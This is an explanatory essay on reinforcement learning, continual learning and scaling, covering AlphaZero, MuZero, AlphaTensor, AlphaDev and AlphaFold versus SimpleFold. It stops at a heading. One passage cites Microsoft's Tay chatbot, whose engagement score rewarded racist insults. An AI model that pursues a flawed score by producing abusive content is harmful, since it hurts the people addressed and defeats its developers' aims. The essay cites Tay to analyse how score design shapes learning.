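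In this example, the argument would fail for an agent with one more parameter, which could represent x² exactly and stop learning. Javed and Sutton expect that real agents will never be able to represent their world exactly, because the world grows more complex as computers do. Even if they are right, developers could keep up by training a new model every few months if the relevant part of the world changes slowly enough for old approximations to stay useful that long.

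### An agent inside its own environment

Experiments on this subject usually make the agent small by restricting its memory or compute. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, instead place the agent inside its environment, so it has to be smaller than the environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. With the right starting pattern, the grid can run any computer program, including a learning agent.

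The agent is a finite patch of the grid. The surrounding cells supply its observations, the cells inside are its memory, and its outputs are its actions. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such a patch can be equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that has a memory and sees only part of its world.

They also prove that there are always behaviours the agent can't produce, because its memory is finite. For example, an agent with ten cells of memory has 2^10 = 1,024 possible memory states. If its observations never change, it can't wait 2,000 steps and then act, because by then it has returned to an earlier state and can only repeat itself.

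To measure how well an agent adapts, they define a quantity called interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

K is again Kolmogorov complexity, so K(future) is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's observations and actions over some coming period. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read the agent's past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple to begin with, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex on its own but predictable from what came before. The highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity, and an agent that seeks interactivity can always use more capacity.

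No program can calculate K in general, so the researchers use prediction errors in practice. The agent learns to predict its own future observations and actions. Its score is the total squared error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus that of the predictor that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 15 and the learning predictor's to 7, the agent scores 8. The paper's main theorem is that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

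The theorem's claim about learning follows almost directly from the definition of the score. A predictor that stops learning is the same as its frozen copy, so their errors are equal and the score is zero. The theorem therefore shows that at least one goal requires an agent to never stop learning, but not that driving a car or designing a drug is such a goal.

The connection between interactivity and adaptability is also speculative, as Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge. A machine that endlessly repeats a random string of 1,000 bits from its memory would score about 1,000 on their original measure, even though it never learns anything.

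Their experiment removes the outside world altogether, and the agent observes only its own actions. To score well, it must act in ways that a frozen predictor gets wrong but a learning predictor can follow. The predictor was always a simple linear one. The researchers compared two kinds of deep network for choosing the actions:

- A nonlinear network with ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero.
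- A linear network with several layers but no ReLU units. However many layers it has, it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

The ReLU network can in principle represent far more than the linear network, but in the test its score collapsed and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear network maintained its score by producing a changing wave. A fixed linear formula could predict a short stretch of the wave, but predicting a longer stretch required updating the formula, as with the straight line and the curve above. Adding layers to the linear network raised its score a lot, while widening the layers raised it only slightly.

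Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the ReLU network suffered from loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time on changing data gets worse at learning new things. In this test, every change in the agent's behaviour changes its data. Earlier work had found that linear methods avoid loss of plasticity. Another factor may be that a linear predictor can predict a linear network's actions more easily.

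These results are a warning about standard deep networks, but not a reason to build large systems from linear ones, which can't represent most of what an agent would need to know. Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology was already a good enough foundation for agents that learn from experience, given suitable algorithms. If standard deep networks can't keep learning in a problem this small, finding those algorithms may be a large part of the work.

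### Simulate the world or learn in it

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable". His proposed cure draws on continual backpropagation, a training method that keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can still learn. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

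Both companies think human data are the wrong foundation, but they disagree about where experience should come from. Ineffable plans to generate it in simulations, which can supply the huge number of attempts that AlphaZero needed. Oak Lab's founders object that the world is far more complex than any simulator. An agent that masters a simulator can still be wrong about anything the simulator's programmers left out.

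The positions are closer than they sound. Silver also wants agents that learn endlessly, and his paper with Sutton recommends a world model that the agent corrects as it goes, in effect a simulator that keeps learning. An agent could practise in simulation first and keep learning after release. The remaining dispute is over how much of the learning can happen before release, which probably differs between tasks. Javed and Sutton's objection is strongest where small details of the world change the right action, and weakest where a rough model is enough, as Newton's mechanics is for most of engineering.

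### Do language models follow the bitter lesson?

People often cite Sutton's essay in support of large language models, the best-known case of a simple method that keeps improving with compute, but Sutton is much less sure that it supports them. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they can grow only until they have used up the text on the internet. Adding more human knowledge makes the models better, which feels good to developers, and in this respect Sutton calls them a classic case of what his essay warns about. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as more scalable methods overtook earlier ones built on human knowledge.

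Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model in normal use gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, so it has no basis for further learning. He sees knowledge as a prediction that the learner can check against what happens, whereas a model trained on text learns what a person would say in a given situation. Patel replied that a model does learn by checking predictions when it predicts the next word and adjusts to surprises. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, and that the model doesn't predict how the world will respond.

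This seems too strong as a description of training. Text includes replies to questions and the results of experiments, so a model learning to predict text must also predict responses. Sutton's claim is more accurate after release, when a model's weights normally stay fixed however surprising the user's answer is. His complaint that language models lack goals also applies mainly to the first stage of training. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where they can check whether a proof or program works.

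Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton agreed that this could work in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers get locked into their first approach. AlphaProof, an example in his own paper with Silver, is a counterexample because it started from human proofs. His forecast may still come true, but the most capable general systems of late 2026 all start from human text.

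They also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton thinks that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial-and-error learning. AI has gained some human abilities before basic animal ones. Language models can solve difficult mathematics problems but still lack the continual learning that every mammal has.

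### Amodei's reply

In February 2026 Patel put to Amodei a version of Sutton's objection, that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute. Amodei suggested that evolution gives people a head start, so a single human lifetime is the wrong comparison. He placed both pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and individual learning.

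In-context learning is the counterpart to learning on the job in this scheme. The model adapts to the material it is given without changing its weights. Amodei told Patel that this falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A model can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read a million words. An engineer might spend six months learning a company's code, which a model can read directly.

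Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and nobody has written all that down. Amodei thought that a model with full control of a computer could study past edits, read viewers' comments and ask the staff questions. He expected pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning to get most of the way to his goal, and thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway.

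The comparison with evolution is a reasonable answer to the complaint about data, but not to Sutton's point about learning after release, since evolution produced animals that keep learning all their lives. In-context learning is a better answer to that point, and Silver and Sutton themselves count adapting in context to feedback from the environment as a form of learning. The adaptation lasts only as long as the material stays in the context, though, and after that the model has to learn it again. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, but Patel noted that users report worse results when contexts get very long.

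## What a problem must supply before AlphaZero's method works

AlphaZero's trained networks rarely transfer, but its algorithm can start from scratch on any problem that provides what the search and the training need. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in a similar way far outside board games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) collected early doubts about such plans, including the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's remark that games are "a very, very unusual thing". The steps of the algorithm show what is unusual about games.

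### Five conditions

The search needs a fast, accurate simulator. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, running 800 simulations per move. Assuming 100 turns per game, that comes to about 3.5 trillion positions. If each position took one second to simulate, a single computer would need more than 100,000 years. If the simulator is fast but inaccurate, the program learns moves that work only in the simulator. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results in games came from settings that programmers can simulate perfectly.

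Training needs a clear score for every finished attempt, because the value network learns to predict that score. A badly chosen score rewards the wrong behaviour. Domingos gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 with the goal of engaging people. According to Domingos, racist insults engaged people best, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

The number of actions must be small enough for the network to give each one a probability and for the search to try the promising ones repeatedly. Silver and colleagues point out that Go is convenient here because a move is just a choice of point on the board. With a trillion possible actions, the network could not list them all, and 800 simulations would reach almost none of them.

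The program must also be able to see everything that matters in the current position. In poker it can't see the opponents' cards, and having to guess them isn't the only difficulty. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold and the bets earn little, so some bluffing makes the strong hands worth more. The value of a bet therefore depends on what the player would have done with other cards, and a search tree that starts from the actual cards leaves this out.

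Noam Brown, then a doctoral student who built poker programs, told Quanta that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information. Programs can handle hidden information. Libratus, built by Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professional poker players by $1.7 million over 20 days in January 2017. Quanta also described StarCraft II, which hides most of the map from each player, as a game that AI could not beat, but AlphaStar made that description outdated in 2019. Neither program used AlphaZero's search, however, so Brown's point still applies to AlphaZero.

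The remaining condition is a supply of opponents or tasks of suitable difficulty. A program that fails at every attempt always gets the same score, so it can't learn which moves helped. Self-play usually avoids this because the opponent is equally strong, though that wasn't enough in Nim with seven heaps. Single-player problems have no opponent, so designers have to find a substitute.

The table applies the five conditions to Go and four other problems.

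| Problem | Cheap, accurate simulator | Clear score | Manageable actions | Visible state | Suitable difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, the rules | Yes, win or loss | Yes, 362 | Yes | Yes, self-play |
| Poker | Yes, the rules and a random deal | Yes, money won | Mostly, though bets vary in size | No, opponents hide their cards | Yes, self-play |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes, exact arithmetic | Yes, number of multiplications | No, often over a trillion | Yes | Partly, as there is no opponent |
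| Medical diagnosis | No, patients vary too much | Partly, as the true answer may come late or never | Mostly, a long list of tests and diagnoses | No, doctors see only signs of the disease | Partly, as nobody can order patients to suit the program |
| Business negotiation | No, nobody can simulate the other side reliably | Partly, as trust and future deals matter as well as profit | No, people can say almost anything | No, each side hides its limits | Partly, as copies of a program may not bargain like people |

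A gap in the table doesn't rule the method out if people can find a way to fill the gap, as DeepMind did in much of its later work.

### How MuZero plans without the rules

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, removes the need for a simulator during the search. It learns three functions:

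- *h* turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- *f* takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

To consider a move and a reply, MuZero applies *h* to the actual position, then *g* with the move, then *g* again with the reply, and finally *f* to evaluate the result:

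s₀ = h(observations), (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, move), (r₂, s₂) = g(s₁, reply), (p, v) = f(s₂)

The search builds its tree much as AlphaZero's does, but uses *g* instead of the rules. MuZero then makes its chosen move in the real game, observes what happens and searches again.

To train, MuZero takes a stretch of a past game and applies *g* to five consecutive actions it played. At each step it compares its predicted reward with the real one, its predicted value with the later results, and its move probabilities with those from the search. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce these errors. Many earlier learned models were trained to predict every pixel, but MuZero's hidden states don't have to resemble the board or screen, so the model can ignore details that affect neither the score nor the choice of move.

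MuZero learns substitutes for everything that AlphaZero's search took from the rules. For example, it soon stops predicting illegal moves, because they never occur in its training games. But it still needs a program that runs the real game, applies the rules, keeps score and lists the legal moves in the current position. MuZero's model also predicts a single outcome for each action, with no allowance for chance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say their method does not directly address games like poker.

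MuZero also needs a lot of experience. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play. A version that learned more from each past playthrough needed 200 million frames per game, or 39 days.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and in Go it became slightly stronger with a smaller network. Its median score over 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score. The previous best program, R2D2, which does not plan ahead, scored 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

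These results also bear on an objection from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who told Quanta Magazine that a learned model is very different from a perfect one, especially when reality is complex. In Go the difference disappeared, as MuZero gained as much from extra search time as AlphaZero did with the exact rules, even when it searched for 100 times as long as in training. But in Atari, more than about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. Finn's objection is also weaker now, because the search no longer needs a perfect simulator, although the training still took place inside one.

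### How errors compound

Small errors in a learned model add up over a long plan. If the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that a plan of *n* steps contains no error is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five steps, about 60% for 50 and 37% for 100. For a 50-step plan to have a 95% chance of containing no error, the model would have to predict each step correctly about 99.9% of the time.

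The assumption that prediction errors are independent is often too optimistic. After one wrong prediction, the model is predicting from a situation that won't occur, and its next predictions may be worse. Search adds to the problem because it looks for the action with the best predicted result, which tends to favor actions whose results the model overestimates. An exact simulator has none of these problems, however long the plan.

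However, many errors are harmless, and MuZero makes a new plan after every real move, so it can adjust its later moves. Training over five steps in a row also trains *g* on its own output. Replanning helps less when an early mistake is irreversible, as it can be in surgery.

### Compressing videos on YouTube

MuZero's first large practical use was in video compression. VP9, a program that YouTube uses widely, assigns each frame a compression level from 0 to 255. Lighter compression looks better but takes more data, and data used on a quiet opening is not available for a later action scene. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues trained MuZero to choose the levels. They used the real VP9 software as the environment, so the results of each choice were exact.

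The score was harder to provide. The goal was the best picture quality within a target size, and no single trade-off between quality and size suited every video. A standard method that penalises excess size was difficult to tune and worked badly. The researchers instead made MuZero compete against its own past results. For each video and target, they kept running averages of the quality and excess size of MuZero's attempts. If both the new attempt and the average were within the target, the attempt scored +1 for better quality than the average and −1 for worse. Otherwise it scored +1 for a smaller excess than the average and −1 for a larger one. Each attempt was therefore a clear win or loss, measured against a standard that rose as MuZero improved.

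On 3,062 test clips, MuZero produced files that were 4.72% smaller on average than those from VP9's usual method at the same quality. A variant that was also rewarded for saving data reached 6.28%. The original version exceeded the target size in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the usual method. These savings were calculated using a quality measure that compares pixels. Under VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers perceive, they were only 0.53% and 1.88%, so even in this well-defined task the measured gain depended heavily on the score that people chose.

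Mandhane and colleagues also found it crucial to train MuZero's network to predict extra facts about the encoding. After training, they dropped the tree search because it takes too long, and used the network's most probable choice instead.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2022) that the system was in use on most of the site's videos. The system has to handle videos it has never seen, so the task is more varied than a board game, but the encoder and the score stay the same.

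### AlphaTensor and the search for faster multiplication

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (square grids of numbers) ordinarily takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Applied twice, it multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game for AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero.

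The game starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that describes the multiplication. For 4 × 4 matrices the block is 16 × 16 × 16. On each turn the player chooses three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, and changes every entry of the block by the rule

new entry (i, j, k) = old entry (i, j, k) − uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ

The player tries to reduce the whole block to zero in as few turns as possible. The player loses one point per turn, and each turn corresponds to one multiplication, so a game that reaches zero in 47 turns gives a correct method with 47 multiplications.

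This game has an exact simulator, a clear score and a visible state, but far too many moves. Even if every number must be 0 or 1, three lists of 16 numbers allow 2⁴⁸ moves, about 280 trillion. AlphaTensor's network therefore proposes a sample of moves instead of rating them all. The researchers added a good deal else:

- They limited the numbers in the lists to a small set, such as −2 to 2, which may exclude some better methods.
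- They made five million practice problems by working backwards. Finding the lists that produce a given block is very hard, but choosing lists at random and computing the block is easy.
- They rewrote each starting block in about 100,000 equivalent forms. A solution to any of them converts into a solution to the original.
- They designed a transformer that ignores the order of rows and columns, because this order does not affect the number of multiplications needed.

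Together these additions greatly improved on a plain AlphaZero program. In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. With ordinary numbers, it reduced the count for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. Training one network on all sizes up to five also worked better than training on a single size, so what it learned transferred within this family of problems.

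Fewer multiplications do not always make a program faster. To find methods that ran fast on a particular chip, Fawzi and colleagues added the measured running time to the score. The resulting methods did less well on a different chip.

Much of the later progress on matrix multiplication has come from other methods. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores the results and builds on the best ones. It does this without training on the target problem, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. The true minimum is between 34 and 48, according to *Neural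 Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026). *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reports 23 new methods that beat Strassen's on very large matrices, found by a search that makes small changes to known methods.

People still contribute much of the progress. Multiplying two very large *n* × *n* matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations, and mathematicians try to lower the proven upper bound on ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of this gain came from the researchers' own reformulation and optimisation program, and the rest from AlphaEvolve's refinements to that program.

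All these methods depend on exact checking and a clear score, so AlphaTensor's success is evidence about the problem as much as about AlphaZero's algorithm. An experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) shows how closely results depend on the score. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number, but scored it only on perfect squares. It found the best solution for every perfect square, but only for some of the other numbers.

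### AlphaDev and other successors

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing very short sorting programs as a game. The system, AlphaDev, adds one processor instruction per turn. Its input is the program so far and what that program does to the computer's memory on test inputs. The score rewards correct output and either a short program or a fast one. The table gives the number of instructions when AlphaDev was rewarded for short programs.

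| Task | AlphaDev | Best human version |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

Engineers translated AlphaDev's programs for sorting three, four and five items into C++ and added them to a standard library that millions of people use. Sorting five items became up to 70% faster. Sorting lists of more than 250,000 items became about 1.7% faster, because sorting a long list involves sorting many short ones.

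People narrowed the problem for AlphaDev too. They wrote rules that removed illegal or redundant instructions, and had the network predict correctness and speed separately. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested an older method that makes random edits to a program. Starting from nothing, it failed to find the best programs after trying as many as 31 trillion, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. When the older method started from a nearly optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on lists of fixed length and used less computation, but AlphaDev found faster programs for lists of varying length. Learning was therefore most useful where people had no good solution to start from, or where a program's length was a poor guide to its speed.

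DeepMind has applied the approach to other computing problems. Its *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports a 30% improvement in hashing, a common way to store and look up data, for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. In trials of AlphaZero for scheduling work in Google's data centres, the share of underused hardware fell by up to 19%. *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) turns memory mapping into a game for MuZero, and AlphaProof also turned formal proof into a game.

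Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily. They did generalise beyond games, but only to problems that people could turn into games, which took considerable work.

### Closed methods and open systems

Birhane and Sumpter (2022), in *The games we play*, argue that methods which learn from data with minimal human input cannot work for complex psychological and social systems, however much computing power they use. A board game is a closed system with fixed rules and a clear boundary, whereas an open system, such as a language or a society, has no natural boundary, keeps changing, and behaves in ways that depend on its history. Any model must leave something out, and what to leave out depends on the modeller's purpose. In their football example, a formula that treats goals as random events helps a bookmaker, but a player needs to know which passes are likely to succeed.

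The argument shows that no single model can capture everything about an open system, but a closed method can still be useful there. The bookmaker's formula, for example, makes money while ignoring almost everything that happens on the pitch. Similarly, YouTube's videos come from an open and changing world, but DeepMind found a closed task within it for MuZero.

Birhane and Sumpter count language as an open system, and cite GPT-2's frequent incoherence on everyday questions as evidence that large language models only reproduce the form of language. Today's models answer such questions well and write working software. People can still dispute whether this amounts to understanding, but the practical barrier has largely gone. This is evidence against a general limit on closed methods, but it does not support AlphaZero's method, because these models first learned from human text.

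Birhane and Sumpter cite findings that learning from data alone worked best for forecasting weather over the next few hours, while models that included physics were better over days or weeks. But in 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on most measures up to ten days ahead. GraphCast still used physics indirectly, because it learned from past weather that scientists had reconstructed with a physical model.

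Their case is strongest for tasks such as predicting criminal behaviour, where people disagree about what the score should measure. What counts as a crime depends on laws and on who has the power to make and enforce them, and both change. A program trained on arrest records would learn to predict arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. More computing power would improve those predictions but would not help produce a definition of crime that everyone accepts.

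## AlphaFold and what happened when its built-in structure was removed

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, which affects what the protein does. Biologists can read the order cheaply from DNA and know billions of sequences, but measuring one structure can take months or years. They had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins by the time *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described AlphaFold 2.

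AlphaZero's method doesn't suit protein folding because it needs a fast, accurate simulator. Simulating the forces between atoms is too slow even for medium-sized proteins, and the physical models are not accurate enough. DeepMind therefore started from structures that laboratories had measured and published in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. These gave it far fewer examples than AlphaZero could generate for itself, so DeepMind built a lot of knowledge about proteins into AlphaFold's design.

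### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, many of them from other species. It lines up their sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, so that each column holds the matching amino acid from every protein. This table contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 12 and 57 touch in the folded protein and have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses the charge at 12, the protein may work properly again only after another mutation reverses the charge at 57. Over many species, the two columns therefore tend to change together, even though the positions are 45 places apart in the chain.

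The network also keeps a table of pairs, in which each cell is a list of numbers describing how two amino acids relate. For a protein of 400 amino acids, the table has 160,000 cells. To fill each cell, the network multiplies features from two columns of the alignment within each sequence, then adds the results across all sequences. This helps it detect columns that vary together.

The cells have to be consistent because they describe a single object in space. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 apart. An estimate of 20 would mean that at least one of the three distances was wrong. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each cell using the two other sides of every triangle it belongs to. In the simpler of its two triangle operations, triangle multiplication, the change to the cell for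 amino acids *i* and *j* is essentially

Σₖ (A zᵢₖ) ⊙ (B zⱼₖ)

Here zᵢₖ is the list of numbers for *i* and *k*, A and B are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The sum runs over every possible third amino acid *k*. The other operation, triangle attention, also learns how much weight to give each *k*. Both operations make it easy for the network to compare the three sides, but neither forces the distances to obey the triangle inequality. Training determines how the network uses the comparison.

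The final part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid body with its own position and orientation. These bodies all start at the same point, and the module moves them into place over several steps. At first it lets the chain break so that it can adjust every part at once. The module is equivariant, so rotating the whole protein rotates the output in the same way. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back through the network several times to refine them.

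Jumper and colleagues say this geometric and physical bias makes AlphaFold 2 learn far more efficiently from limited data. They left other things for the network to learn. For example, it forms hydrogen bonds correctly without a built-in formula for scoring them.

DeepMind also used AlphaFold 2's own predictions as training data. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and DeepMind kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures, which considerably improved accuracy. Like self-play, this procedure lets a system generate its own training data, but without rules like those of Go to check the results. AlphaFold 2 could already reach high accuracy with the measured structures alone.

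In the CASP contest, held every two years, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's backbones had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2's median GDT score, which measures how much of a protein is close to its true position, was 92.4 out of 100. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in the contest's overall ranking, against 92.1 for second place.

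AlphaFold's accuracy depended on related sequences as well as on the network. It fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and going beyond 100 helped only a little. When DeepMind removed two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes, the average GDT score on CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

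### What AlphaFold 3 dropped and kept

AlphaFold 2's structure module describes molecules as chains of amino acids, which doesn't fit DNA or a drug. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes one system meant to handle nearly every kind of molecule in the Protein Data Bank. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, the model receives atom coordinates with random noise added and learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

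The new module has no built-in rotational symmetry. DeepMind instead rotated and shifted the structures at random during training, so the network had to learn that orientation doesn't matter. Earlier tests on AlphaFold 2 had shown that removing most of the structure module's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy. AlphaFold 3 also processes the alignment in 4 blocks of layers, down from 48 in AlphaFold 2. It keeps the table of pairs and its triangle operations largely unchanged, still with 48 blocks.

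DeepMind kept structure that is more general than much of what it dropped. Triangles constrain the distances between any objects in space, so the same operations work for a protein, a strand of DNA or a drug. Treating amino acids as rigid bodies is useful only for proteins. Rotational symmetry also holds for every molecule, so this case differs from convolution's assumptions about Go. DeepMind dropped the built-in symmetry to make the model simpler.

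AlphaFold 3 predicted single proteins and protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes. Because DeepMind changed many things at once, the result shows that a leading system can do without built-in symmetry, but not how much that symmetry affects accuracy. Measuring the effect takes controlled comparisons at several scales.

Removing the old module also caused new errors. Some regions of proteins have no fixed shape, but the diffusion model tended to predict one for them. DeepMind greatly reduced this problem by adding predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which show such regions as long loose loops, to the training data. So although AlphaFold 3 has less built into its architecture than AlphaFold 2, it was trained partly on the output of a system with more built in. AlphaFold 3 also sometimes predicts the mirror image of part of a molecule,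 which can have different effects in the body. This happened in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark, even though DeepMind penalised such errors when choosing among predictions.

### SimpleFold

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Apple removed much more. In *SimpleFold*, they built a protein predictor from standard transformer blocks, with no alignment, no table of pairs, no triangle operations and no built-in rotational symmetry. They trained six versions, ranging from 100 million to 3 billion parameters.

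SimpleFold uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In training, it receives a mixture of the true coordinates *x* and random noise ε:

xₜ = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

SimpleFold learns to predict the direction from noise to structure, x − ε. Suppose a coordinate's true value is 10, the noise is 2 and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and the correct prediction is 10 − 2 = 8. Moving at a speed of 8 for the remaining 0.75 units of time adds 6, which gives 10. To predict a new protein's structure, SimpleFold starts from noise and takes many small steps of this kind.

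Some knowledge of proteins remains in the design. The network groups atoms by amino acid, and in its outer layers an atom exchanges information only with atoms from nearby parts of the chain. It also receives a typical shape for each amino acid from a rule-based chemistry program. An extra training term penalises errors in the distances between neighbouring atoms.

SimpleFold uses ESM2, a language model for proteins, instead of an alignment. Researchers trained ESM2 to fill in missing amino acids in a huge collection of sequences, and through this training it learned many of the regularities that an alignment shows. SimpleFold uses the version of ESM2 with 3 billion parameters, so the smallest SimpleFold model depends on a network about 30 times its size.

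The main measure in Apple's tests is the TM-score, which compares the overall shape of a prediction with the true structure. After placing one on top of the other as well as possible, it averages the following quantity over all *L* amino acids:

1 / (1 + (d / d₀)²)

Here *d* is the distance between an amino acid's predicted and true positions, and d₀ is a scale that grows with the length of the protein. For 150 amino acids, d₀ is about 4.6 ångströms. An amino acid in the right place counts as 1, one that is 4.6 ångströms off counts as 0.5, and one twice as far off counts as 0.2. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right. An amino acid never counts as less than 0, however far off it is, so one badly placed loop lowers the score only a little.

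The table gives mean TM-scores on 183 proteins from CAMEO22, a set of recently solved structures, and on 70 harder ones from CASP14.

| System | Information about related proteins | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Alignment | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| ESMFold | Language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |
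| SimpleFold, 360 million parameters | Language model | 0.826 | 0.674 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Language model | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the fairest comparison because it also uses a language model, but it keeps the table of pairs and triangle operations. SimpleFold roughly matched it with much less built-in structure, scoring slightly lower on CAMEO22 and slightly higher on CASP14. The CASP14 lead is uncertain because both systems had a median TM-score of 0.792.

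AlphaFold 2 scored far higher than both ESMFold and SimpleFold on CASP14. Much of that gap probably comes from the alignment, because ESMFold also has triangle operations but fell just as far behind. Another part may come from SimpleFold's training objective, flow matching. When other researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 with flow matching, its CASP14 score fell from 0.845 to 0.740. A generative system can produce several plausible shapes for a protein, but these benchmarks usually count only one as correct.

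Larger versions of SimpleFold did better, especially on the harder proteins. Between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, the CASP14 score rose by 0.046, or about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, SimpleFold would need around a trillion parameters to match AlphaFold 2. This forecast is very rough, and the largest version also had about four times as much training data as the others.

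### Where the training structures came from

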